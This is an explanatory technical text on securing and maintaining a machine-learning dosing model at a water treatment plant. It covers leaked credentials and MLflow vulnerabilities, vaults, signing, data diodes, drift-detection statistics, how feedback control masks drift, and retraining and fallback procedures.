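Many secrets leak because developers type them into programs that they then share. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI applications on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 3,418 different secrets in 4,846 applications, or about one application in 200. The most common type, with 662 cases, was the RSA private key, which can sign files or identify a server. Hugging Face scans for secrets automatically, yet 3,209 of its applications had secrets in their source code.

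Copying spreads leaked credentials. An official Replicate application contained a token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in the software packages of 76 other applications.

Keeping secrets out of the code does not fully prevent leaks, because a program can still print them in its log. Hugging Face let anyone read the logs of public applications. Gu and colleagues used software to flag 936 applications that might be printing secrets there, checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would be real leaks. The waterworks could make the same mistake if its training program printed all its settings, including the historian password, at the start of each run. The password would then stay in the training record for as long as the plant kept that record.

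These figures do not cover private systems inside companies. For public software of all kinds, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by GitGuardian, which sells products for detecting leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 23.8 million secrets in changes made to public GitHub code during 2024, and at least one secret in 4.61% of 69.6 million repositories. The paper also cites earlier research that found many leaked secrets still worked long after they were exposed. Deleting a password from the latest version of a program leaves it in the older versions, so the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one.

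### Flaws in tracking and registry software

MLflow is an open-source program that records training runs and includes a model registry. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports more than 60 million downloads a month, though that figure does not show how many plants use it.

In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow to steal cloud credentials. MLflow can send a message to a web address when a model changes, and a test function lets users try the address and see the reply. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026), MLflow checked the original address but not the addresses it redirected to. Without logging in, an attacker could supply an acceptable address that redirected MLflow to the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs on the rented machine. MLflow then showed the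 attacker the service's reply.

The security company watchTowr, quoted by Arghire, said attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) notes that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, two days after publication.

MLflow's login system had other flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026) describes a configuration file with a built-in default password that let remote attackers run programs as the administrator. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) dates the original report to October 2025 and lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. A plant that installed version 3.15.0 to stop the August attacks would therefore still have had the default password, unless someone had changed it.

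In MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier, some functions needed no login even when the administrator had turned logins on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns that outsiders could submit jobs, read the results and insert false data into experiment records. Those false records could make a lineage query return wrong results. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* dates the first attempted attack to July 20, 2026, five months after the corrected version came out. CrowdSec is a security vendor that observes attacks through its own network.

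Switching products may not help much. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) collected 251 vulnerabilities publicly reported since January 2024 in 18 AI software projects and found similar flaws in projects with similar functions. *InferD* (2026) traces part of the problem to developers who assume that their software will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate it. Many operators do not isolate it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,012 publicly reachable endpoints for language models, more than 40% of which used unencrypted connections. Anyone on the network path could read a token sent over such a connection.

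### Fitting the standard remedies to a plant

Zero trust is a security approach that gives no user or program access merely for being on the internal network. In April 2026, five US government bodies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using it in plants. The agencies tell owners to assume an intruder has already got in, but warn that applying office security methods wholesale would be neither reasonable nor feasible.

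#### Vaults and shared passwords

A vault is a program that stores secrets in encrypted form, releases them only to permitted users and programs, and logs each request. At the waterworks, the export program would fetch the historian password from the vault when needed, so engineers would not have to put the password in the code. The vault could also change the password regularly.

A vault is an attractive target. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace the affected ones. A vault can also cause an outage if the model server restarts and cannot reach it. CISA recommends designing each part of the plant network to keep working without outside connections, which is a good reason to put a vault for plant secrets inside the plant.

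Some field devices have fixed passwords. A vault can keep such a password out of notebooks and code, but nobody can change it after a leak. The plant then has to restrict access to the device itself, for example by placing it behind a gateway that checks who is connecting.

Operators often share one account so that whoever is on shift can act immediately. CISA accepts that this may be necessary on existing equipment, if the plant controls physical access and has a procedure for departing employees. A password vault makes it easier to change the shared password when somebody leaves. But the plant cannot tell from a shared account who approved a model. The waterworks could keep the shared account for running the process and require personal accounts for approving model releases, which are rarely urgent.

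#### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. The short lifetime offers less protection against an intruder who can keep requesting new credentials, as the MLflow attackers could until someone fixed the server.

Short lifetimes also make the plant depend on the issuer, the system that supplies new credentials. If a credential lasts for time L and the plant renews it at age R, the plant can survive an issuer outage of at least L − R, while a thief can use a stolen credential for up to L. A 24-hour certificate renewed every eight hours allows a 16-hour outage. That might suit a plant with a reliable connection, but not a remote pumping station that loses its link for a week. The station could use a 90-day certificate and renew it after 60 days, which would allow a 30-day outage but let a thief use a stolen certificate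 for up to 90 days.

An isolated plant can run its own issuer instead but, as with a private Sigstore service, must then secure it.

#### A separate identity for each program

If the export program, the training program and the model server share one login, an intruder in any of them gets the permissions of all three. Workload identity gives each program its own login. The machine or platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity to the credential issuer, which supplies a credential with only the permissions that program needs. At the waterworks, the export program could read the historian but not write to it, and the model server could not start training jobs.

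This also limits the damage from downloaded models, which can contain code as well as weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) estimates that about 45,000 repositories on model-sharing sites contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Such code could use any secret available to the program that loaded the model.

Some controllers support permissions for individual data points, so the waterworks could allow the model server to write only the dose setpoint. The waterworks should not use the office login system for this. CISA advises against connecting office and plant identity systems directly, because intruders who steal credentials that work in both can use them to move from the office into the plant.

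Where the plant's protocols lack authentication, a gateway can add it. The plant can also monitor the timing of messages. The model sends one dose a minute, so a second dose ten seconds later should raise an alarm. An attacker who blocked the real server and sent one false dose a minute would not trigger the alarm.

#### Hardware keys and two-person release

A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key and uses it internally. A computer sends it the hash of a model's manifest and gets back a signature, but cannot copy the key. An intruder who controls that computer could still use the device to sign a malicious model. The plant can reduce this risk by disconnecting the device between releases and requiring someone to enter a code for each signature.

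Requiring two people to sign each release protects against a single dishonest or careless employee. The plant server could require signatures from two of three named engineers, each with a separate key, so one absence would not block a release. Both engineers should compare the manifest's hash with the one in the test report, because otherwise the second may approve whatever the first has signed. The rule also fails if one person can use two of the keys, or if both approvals come from a shared account.

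This fits well with the change procedures many plants already have. CISA calls for engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews before a change, then formal authorisation, with a full backup immediately before and after the change. An urgent return to the previous model should not have to wait for all these steps, so the two engineers can approve that version in advance as the permitted replacement.

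### When a credential cannot be checked

If the model server's certificate expires, a system that fails open will keep accepting doses from the server, while one that fails closed will refuse them.

Failing open keeps the model in control, but an attacker who could set the controller's clock forward might make every certificate appear expired and then send doses without a valid key. Failing closed blocks those doses, but the process can still become unsafe if the controller holds the last dose. A dose of 31.7 milligrams per litre, set at 42 NTU, would be far too low when the river reached 90 NTU and needed 57.3. The controller should therefore refuse the model's doses and switch to the fallback controller. The fallback must not depend on the same certificate or issuer, or both could fail together.

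A certificate can expire without anyone having attacked the plant. If the signature is otherwise valid and comes from the usual key, the waterworks might raise an alarm at once but allow seven days' grace. It should allow no grace for an invalid signature or a key that staff have reported stolen. CISA notes that signing messages is generally safer than encrypting them, because an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages remain readable. A controller could still read a dose sent in a signed, unencrypted message and apply the grace period, whereas an encrypted connection might refuse to open.

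The right choice also depends on the action. Installing a new model or exporting historian data can wait until morning. But an operator must be able to stop the dosing pump even if the login system is down. CISA treats emergency access as essential and suggests "break-glass" accounts for emergencies only, with limited lifespans and strict auditing. At the waterworks, a physical stop switch beside the pump would let operators stop it without logging in.

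The waterworks should test whichever option it chooses by letting a certificate expire on a spare controller. Otherwise, staff may first discover the equipment's default behaviour during a real outage.

### Sending data out without letting anyone in

The waterworks can avoid some secrets by sending data to the cloud training program instead of letting the program log in to the historian to collect it. The program then does not need a password that works inside the plant.

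A data diode physically restricts data to one direction, whereas an attacker might get through a firewall by exploiting a flaw in it or a mistake in its settings. One common design has a light transmitter on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can return. The plant sends copies of its readings through the fibre to a second historian outside, and the training program logs in there. Someone who stole that login could read or falsify the copies but could not reach the originals.

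Engineers sign each export inside the plant, so checking the signature would reveal changes to the copy. The plant should also number the messages so that the receiver can detect a missing one, because it cannot ask the sender to repeat it. CISA and its partners recommend sending only the features or summaries that the AI system needs, through one-way transfers and audited staging areas. For the dosing model, though, summaries could smooth out the effects of storms in the data.

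One-way transfer works well for a model used only for advice. An attacker who took over a maintenance model outside the plant could mislead an engineer with a false prediction, but would have no network route from the model to the pump.

The dosing model's setpoints must reach the controller. If the model ran in the cloud, 1,440 setpoints a day would enter the plant through an incoming connection, which would need a credential to protect it. Running the model on the plant server keeps the setpoints inside the plant, although the server still needs a key to identify itself to the controller. New versions of the model must still come from outside. The waterworks can bring them in on removable media a few times a year and check their signatures before installation. This avoids a permanent incoming connection, but the media could still carry malicious files.

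## Drift: detecting that a model no longer fits the process

Signatures and securely stored keys can show that the waterworks is still running the model it approved. But that model can become less accurate, because its weights stay fixed while the river, the sensors and the plant change.

### Data drift and concept drift

Let x stand for the model's 20 readings at one moment and y for the dose that would treat the water properly. The probability of any combination of the two is a product of two factors:

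p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

Here p(x) is how often those readings occur, and p(y | x) is how likely each dose is to be the right one for them. Data drift is a change in p(x), and concept drift is a change in p(y | x). The two can happen together. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses the term "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) without a change in p(y | x).

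An unusually wet winter that makes turbidity above 60 NTU common would cause data drift. The right dose for each reading does not change, so the model may still perform well if it was trained on data from enough storms, but may perform poorly otherwise.

Suppose rain washes dissolved matter out of a peat bog upstream. A turbidimeter measures particles, so it still shows 42 NTU. But the dissolved matter also reacts with the coagulant, so the right dose rises from 31.7 to 38 milligrams per litre. This change in the right dose for the same turbidity reading is called concept drift.

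Further evidence can separate drift from sensor faults, planned changes and attacks:

| Cause | Example at the waterworks | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | A wet winter brings more storms | A second instrument confirms the readings, and the model's doses still work |
| Concept drift | Dissolved matter raises the dose needed | The readings look normal, but tests on the water call for a different dose |
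| Sensor fault | An ageing pH probe reads 0.3 too high | A hand-collected sample disagrees with the probe |
| Planned change | The plant switches to a stronger coagulant | The maintenance log gives the date |
| Attack | An intruder falsifies the flow reading | A reading that reaches the staff by another route disagrees |

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists new process settings, ageing equipment and degraded sensors among the causes of concept drift. This grouping is mathematically fair, since even a faulty probe changes the relation between the recorded pH and the right dose. But the plant still has to find the cause, because the remedy for a faulty probe is a new probe. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) warn in *Learn to Adapt* that an attacker may also move readings slowly enough to avoid an alarm.

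Comparing sensors can expose faults even when the sensors measure different things. *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* (Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues, 2026) predicted each sensor's reading from the other sensors on five air-quality devices in Brussels, then monitored the difference. The method reliably flagged artificial drift in temperature, humidity and carbon monoxide, but worked less well for pressure and visible light. It detected disagreement between sensors but could not identify the faulty one. For water networks, *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds to tell contamination from a sensor offset, which it treats as concept drift.

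### Comparing live readings with the training data

The population stability index (PSI) sorts the readings of one sensor into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in training. If aᵢ is the training share of bin i and bᵢ the live share, then

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test adds up the shares from the lowest reading to the highest and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. Suppose engineers choose four turbidity bins that each hold 25% of the training readings, and the live readings fall into them in shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40%:

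| Turbidity bin | Training share | Live share | Contribution to PSI | Running totals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 | 25% and 10% | 0.15 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 50% and 30% | 0.20 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 | 75% and 60% | 0.15 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

The index is about 0.23 and the largest gap is 0.20. A full KS test uses every reading instead of bins, so it might find a slightly larger gap within a bin.

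Companies commonly treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as drift, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). By that rule of thumb, these readings would raise an alarm.

In the KS test, the size of gap that counts as evidence of a change depends on the number of readings. With n independent live readings and a much larger training table, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.63/√n in 1% of tests. For an hour's 60 readings, this limit is 0.21, so a gap of 0.20 would fall just below it. For a day's 1,440 readings, the limit is 0.04, and the same gap would be very strong evidence of a change.

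With that much data, the test also flags changes too small to matter. Eck and colleagues (2022), whom Solozobov cites, ran KS tests on supply-chain models in service and found that every result was highly statistically significant but not operationally meaningful.

PSI with a fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, because small samples push the index up. With B bins and n independent readings, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. Ten bins and 50 readings give 0.18, which is close to the alarm threshold.

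Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how batch size affects false alarms by drawing daily batches at random from one census dataset, so that the data never drifted. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. The KS test results are harder to trust, because Singh reports that a correction for testing many columns greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results are identical with and without it.

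The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of statistic. A day in January will never resemble two whole years of data, so the waterworks should compare it with earlier Januaries. In Solozobov's trial on 11 years of loans, the reference stayed fixed, so ordinary change pushed the combined severity score to its maximum in the later years.

### Sequential tests

PSI and the KS test need a batch of readings. A sequential test updates its result with each new value, so it can accumulate small deviations that would mean little alone. A widely used one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page proposed in 1954. Papers on machine learning usually call it the Page–Hinkley test, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains. The formula is

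Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K), starting from U₀ = 0

Xᵢ is the newest value, μ₀ is its normal average, and K is an allowance for harmless deviations. The test raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold h.

Staff at the waterworks could do one jar test a day, stirring different doses into beakers of river water to find the best dose. Let X be the jar-test dose minus the model's dose, with μ₀ = 0, K = 0.5 and h = 4 milligrams per litre. If the right dose rises by 1.5, then U grows by an average of 1 a day and passes the threshold on about the fifth day. By then the model has sent 7,200 doses. The formula detects only a rise, so the plant would keep a second sum to detect falls.

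Raising h from 4 to 8 delays the alarm to about the ninth day but makes false alarms much rarer. If the daily differences are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, false alarms occur about every 340 days with a threshold of 4 and about every 52 years with a threshold of 8. The trade-off is usually worse on real data, because successive errors tend to be related.

### The burden of false alarms

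Testing 20 inputs every hour at the 1% level means 480 tests a day. Even if nothing has changed, about five will give false alarms each day, or 1,750 a year. If harmful drift occurs twice a year, only about one alarm in 900 will matter, and operators will probably stop reading them.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. To cut false alarms to one a month, the waterworks would have to test at a level of about 0.007%. The gap needed to trigger the KS test on an hour's readings would rise from 0.21 to 0.29.

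All these figures assume independent readings, but the river at 14:01 is nearly the same as at 14:00. If consecutive readings have correlation ρ, and the correlation fades steadily over time, the average of n readings is only as precise as the average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, a day's 1,440 readings count as only 37. The right limit for the KS gap would then be roughly 0.27, not 0.04, and a plant using the textbook limit would get an alarm almost every day.

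*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports the same problem in network traffic. A method that assumed independence produced heavily inflated statistics, so it needed a higher threshold and then missed later changes.

A better way to set thresholds is to replay a long stretch of the plant's own good data and count the alarms. This keeps the correlations that the formulas leave out.

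Another common measure is to require several exceedances in a row. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) requires three consecutive observations beyond a 99% limit. If readings were independent, three in a row would exceed the limit by chance about once in a million times. The benefit is much smaller in a plant, because when one reading strays beyond the limit, the readings next to it often do too.

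The waterworks can also decide which alarms need a person's attention. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* (Oliveira and Silva, 2026) describes a method for forecasting electricity demand that treats a change in the raw data as a preliminary signal and acts only when the forecasting error has also risen and stayed high. Provided the waterworks measures whether its doses are right, it could record a shift in turbidity alone in a weekly report and alert the engineer on duty when the doses have also become worse.

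### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Take the case in which p(x) stays the same and only p(y | x) changes. A detector receives the 20 readings and anything the software can calculate from them, including the model's doses, but no outcomes. A short argument shows that it cannot detect the change:

1. The detector's rule divides all possible sequences of readings into those that raise an alarm and those that do not.
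2. The chance of an alarm is therefore the total probability of the sequences that raise one.
3. Each of those sequences is exactly as likely after the change as before, because only the right doses have changed.
4. The chance of an alarm after the change therefore equals the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, which is the false-alarm rate.

If drift leaves the distribution of readings unchanged, a detector that uses only those readings and has a 1% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm in 1% of tests after the drift, which is no better than chance. More elaborate calculations on the same readings do not help. Monitoring the model's confidence in its output does not help either, because that confidence is also calculated from the readings.

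The argument holds only if the whole sequence of readings behaves as before, including how the readings vary together and over time. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank shares, and stresses that having each input look unchanged on its own is not enough. If peat water always arrived with high flow and low temperature, a detector might notice that the combination had become more common, but it could not tell whether the right dose had changed.

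Experimental results are consistent with the proof. Solozobov altered the outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million loans but not the applicants' details, and the readings of all four label-free monitors stayed exactly the same. The monitors never received the outcomes, so this result confirms that the software worked as designed more than it tests the theory.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, added artificial drift to seven real data streams, one of them from gas sensors, and ranked 14 detectors. A detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first on every stream when they abruptly shuffled the input columns, but its average rank was 13.1 when they abruptly changed only the labels. An input-only detector in *What Changed?* (2026) raised no false alarms but missed every concept drift.

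In the peat example, the relation between readings and dose changed only because none of the 20 sensors measures dissolved matter. Adding a sensor that does and retraining the model would turn this hidden concept drift into data drift, which input tests can detect. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a dosing model that takes total organic carbon, a measure of organic matter in the water, as one of its eight inputs. Other unmeasured changes, such as a weak batch of coagulant, could still cause hidden concept drift.

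### Laboratory results that arrive late

Outcomes are not subject to the limit because they depend on p(y | x). At the waterworks, they include jar-test results and the turbidity of the treated water.

Staff first have to match each result with the dose that produced it. If the treatment tanks hold 2,000 cubic metres, water takes four hours to pass through at 500 cubic metres an hour but five hours at 400. A fixed delay of four hours would pair some results with the wrong dose, especially during storms, when both the flow and the dose change quickly.

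The turbidity of treated water shows whether a dose worked, but not which dose would have been right. Cloudy water can come from too much coagulant as well as too little. A jar test determines the right dose directly but takes time and money. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that in process plants, new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, while wrong estimates continue to affect control and alarms.

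Early, incomplete outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink used a historical simulation with about 100 US shares to score how well different methods separated good days from bad, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. Combining the model's own uncertainty estimates scored about 0.55. A CUSUM on partial outcomes, which were available before the forecast period ended, scored 0.796. The size of the gain may differ at a waterworks, but the plant has a similar early signal in the turbidity of the water leaving the settling tank, before filtration.

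The plant does not need a jar-test result for every dose. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes methods that need true answers for only a subset of the data. At least some jar tests should take place at random times, because staff who test only when the water looks cloudy will miss drift that wastes coagulant while the water stays clear.

Drift also takes longer to detect when there are few results. Iovine and colleagues tested ADWIN, a detector that compares the averages of older and newer results, on artificial data with gradual drift. When ADWIN detected a drift, it needed an average of 405 to 603 labelled examples to do so, depending on the model it monitored. At one jar test a day, collecting 405 examples would take more than 13 months.

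The CUSUM in the earlier example needed only five jar tests, partly because it assumed a sudden and fairly large change. It also used the size of each error, whereas the benchmark recorded only whether each answer was right. The waterworks should therefore store the best dose from each jar test, not just whether the model's dose passed.

### How feedback control hides drift

A controller that holds a measured value at its setpoint removes the evidence of change from that measurement.

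Suppose the waterworks adds lime to hold the pH at 7.0 before the coagulant goes in, and the dosing model receives this corrected pH. When acidic peat water arrives, the pH starts to fall, the controller speeds up the lime pump, and the pH returns to 7.0.

Over a small range, the pH is roughly gu + d, where u is the pump speed, g is the effect of each point of speed, and d is the combined effect of everything else. To hold the pH at a setpoint r, the controller must settle at u = (r − d)/g. If the peat water would otherwise lower the pH by 0.6, and each 10 points of pump speed raise it by 0.2, the controller increases the pump speed from 40% to 70%. The pH chart shows only a brief dip. It would show a lasting fall only if the pump reached 100% and the controller could not raise it further.

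A drift test on the model's pH input would therefore detect no change, even though the lime pump is running at nearly twice its usual speed. The higher pump speed shows that the water has changed, and a jar test can then determine whether it needs a different dose.

A faulty sensor inside the loop is more dangerous. If the pH probe reads 0.3 too high, the controller slows the pump until the display shows 7.0 and the actual pH is 6.7. Plotting the displayed pH more carefully would not reveal the fault, because the reading is at its setpoint.

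The waterworks should monitor what the controllers do as well as what they achieve:

- **Valve positions and pump speeds.** A pump also speeds up when the flow rises, so the useful signal is the difference between its actual speed and the speed that is normal for the current conditions.
- **Time spent near a limit.** A pump that often runs above 90% has little capacity left for the next disturbance.
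- **Corrections to the model's dose.** If operators keep adding 3 milligrams per litre, the treated water may stay clear while the model gets worse.
- **Takeovers by the fallback controller.** More frequent takeovers may mean that the model is meeting conditions it did not learn.

*OperAItor* (2026) describes a monitor for chemical plants that includes controller outputs for this reason. Of its 42 inputs, 34 are process measurements. The monitor uses principal component analysis, which learns how signals normally move together and measures how far new readings depart from that pattern. A monitor like this could flag a fast lime pump combined with a normal pH and flow, even if each value had occurred before.

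*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) gives a rule for interpreting such alarms. The method tracks two statistics for each part of a plant. If both exceed their limits, the controller cannot compensate and there is a fault. If one returns to normal after the other has raised an alarm, the controller has compensated and the process has settled into a steady state that the training data did not include. Operators could reasonably ignore the second kind of alarm because the process is under control, but the engineer responsible for the model should not ignore it.

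### What comparisons of detectors have measured

There are few published figures on how quickly detectors find slow drift in working plants or how often they give false alarms. *Evaluation of Drift Detection Algorithms in the Condition Monitoring Domain* (Estaji, Götzinger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the problem. It compares CUSUM with two detectors based on averages for spotting signs of equipment wear, and describes each as having benefits and limitations.

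Studies of related problems give more precise figures. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* tests detectors on HAI, a public dataset from an industrial control testbed. The best detector predicts each reading from earlier readings and control signals, then checks the prediction errors. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare fault detectors.

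| Source | Data and type of change | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iovine and colleagues, ADWIN | Artificial data, gradual concept drift | 405 to 603 labelled examples, with 20 to 40% of drifts missed | One per 4,365 to 9,728 examples |
| *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* | Boiler testbed, 34 attacks | Median of 6 seconds, with 32 attacks found | 0.24 a day |
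| *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* | Simulated chemical plant, faults | Average of 5.6 samples | 0.97% |

The short delays are for attacks and faults, which usually disturb a process much faster than an ageing sensor or a changing river does. The boiler result also depends on the scoring. The detector found 27 of the 34 attacks if an alarm has to start between the beginning of an attack and one minute after its end. At one sample a minute, its false-alarm rate of 0.97% would mean 14 false alarms a day.

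Rankings of detectors do not transfer well either. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors, including DDM, which watches for a rise in a model's error rate. DDM had the fewest false alarms when it monitored one type of model, averaging one every 238,456 examples, but the most with another type, averaging one every 1,408. *What Changed?* tested settings for each detector to find one that gave no false alarms on unchanged artificial data. None of those tested worked for DDM. One did for the Page–Hinkley test, but the test then missed every drift in one set of streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of them.

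Cerqueira and colleagues found that SEED and STEPD, two less familiar detectors, were the most consistent, and that most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. Their benchmark supplies the correct answer immediately after each prediction and shuffles the data, which removes the correlation in time. Artificial data often lack this correlation too. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of drifting data and found none between successive samples. Detectors that do well under these conditions could give many more false alarms in a plant.

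The steel-plant trial by Bayram and colleagues used real process data to predict the pressure a vacuum pump would reach. At its most sensitive setting, their drift detector triggered 20 retrainings and the average error was below 0.51, while retraining at fixed intervals took 30 retrainings and gave an error just under 0.58. The detector therefore seems to have triggered retraining at useful moments, but the paper does not report how many of the 20 alarms were false or how long the drift had lasted before each one. The fourfold cut in latency it reports is in computing time.

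The waterworks can get its own figures by adding artificial drift to past data, for instance a turbidity offset that grows to 10 NTU over a month, and timing the alarm. Oliveira and Silva did something similar with simulated electricity demand, which they raised by 10 to 50% over a month. They chose detector settings that gave no alarms on the raw data in a drift-free February.

However, one quiet month is weak evidence. If false alarms arrive at random, having none in 29 days is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every ten days. To show that they come less than once a month, the waterworks would need about three months of good data without an alarm, and it should not count any months it used to choose the settings.

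## Retraining and replacing a model in a running plant

After a drift alarm, the waterworks must keep dosing river water with coagulant while engineers look for the cause. Retraining is one possible response, and usually the slowest.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What happens | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The controller keeps the last good dose | A signal drops out for a few minutes | The water changes in the meantime |
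| Restrict | Engineers narrow the model's limits, or an operator approves its doses | The model is wrong only in some conditions | The right dose lies outside the new limits |
| Fall back | The fallback controller sets the dose | Nobody yet knows the cause | The fallback uses the same faulty sensor |
| Roll back | Engineers reinstall an earlier model | The trouble began with a new release | The process has changed since that model's training |
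| Retrain | Engineers train a new model on newer data | The process has changed for good | The new data are false or too few |

The safe length of a hold depends on how fast the process can change. In the dosing formula used so far, each extra NTU adds about 0.53 milligrams per litre to the dose. If the plant can tolerate an error of 2 milligrams per litre, it can hold the dose until turbidity might have changed by 3.75 NTU. In a storm that raises the river's turbidity by half an NTU a minute, the plant can hold the dose for seven and a half minutes.

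A restriction can last much longer. If jar tests show that the model's doses are good below 60 NTU but too low above it, the model can keep control on ordinary days and an operator can set the dose during storms.

Retraining is slow mainly because it requires the right doses, which the historian may not contain. Once the model controls the pump, the historian records the model's own doses. In the peat example, dissolved matter raised the right dose from 31.7 to 38 milligrams per litre, but a new model trained on the historian's doses would learn to give 31.7 again. The plant has to find the right doses with jar tests instead, and one test a day gives only about 60 results in two months. With so few, engineers might do better to fit a simple correction to the existing model than to train a new one.

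### Handing over to the fallback controller

The fallback at the waterworks could be a formula that sets the dose from turbidity and flow. Many other processes use a PID controller, which calculates its output from the current error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing.

Switching control from a model to a PID controller can cause a sudden change in output if the PID has accumulated error while idle. Suppose a model holds a heater half a degree below the PID's setpoint while the PID runs in parallel without controlling anything. The PID keeps adding up that half-degree error, and after a few hours its output may be at full heat. If it then takes over, the heater jumps to maximum. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller track the actual output, so that it starts from the current value.

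Control should not return to the model as soon as its output is back within the permitted range, because the model and the fallback controller could then alternate every few minutes. The waterworks could require an operator to approve the switch back to the model.

The fallback also needs maintenance. If the plant switches to a stronger coagulant and updates only the model, the fallback formula will set too high a dose when it is next used. Running the plant on the fallback for a few hours each month would expose such an error and give operators practice with it.

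### When the process has moved on

If model 6 gives erratic doses from the day it is installed, and nothing else in the plant has changed, reinstalling model 5 with its own scaling constants and limits should restore the earlier behaviour. The rollback approval that the engineers signed in advance needs a higher sequence number than model 6's approval, or the plant server will reject it.

A reinstalled model may not suit the plant's current conditions. In the earlier lineage example, a badly calibrated turbidimeter spoiled the March data behind models 5 and 6, which leaves model 4 as the latest clean version. Suppose the plant switched in June to a coagulant that works at a 20% lower dose. At 42 NTU the right dose is now about 25.4 milligrams per litre, but model 4 still gives 31.7. Its signature is valid, and it passes its original acceptance test because the test data also date from before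 the switch.

The engineers could multiply model 4's output by 0.8, but that would create a new version that needs its own test. They would be safer running on an updated fallback formula while they retrain the model without the March data. To avoid discovering the problem during an emergency, the plant should regularly run its approved replacement model on recent readings, compare the doses with jar tests, and withdraw the approval if the two no longer agree. It should do the same check whenever it plans a change to the process.

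### Frequent retraining in automotive plants

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has automated most of these decisions. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run since 2023 in automotive plants that process polymers. The system manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines.

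Each product on each line has its own physics model and control policy. The physics model takes the last 120 time steps of signals such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of results such as melt temperature and part dimensions. The control policy recommends setpoints. It learns by trial and error on the physics model instead of the real machine, using a score for each outcome.

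A scheduling program reviews every pair once a week. When a pair needs retraining, the software follows a strict order:

1. It extracts recent production data and checks whether they are suitable.
2. It trains several physics models of different designs and tests them on production runs kept out of training. If none passes, it selects other data and tries once more. After a second failure it abandons the cycle and leaves a PID controller in charge.
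3. Once a physics model has passed, it trains several control policies against that model and tests them. If none passes, the PID controller again takes charge.
4. It installs the best policy beside the production line, provided the policy outperforms the current one and meets fixed minimum scores.

The physics model has to be retrained first because the policy would otherwise learn from that model's errors. If only the policy has deteriorated, the software retrains it against the existing physics model.

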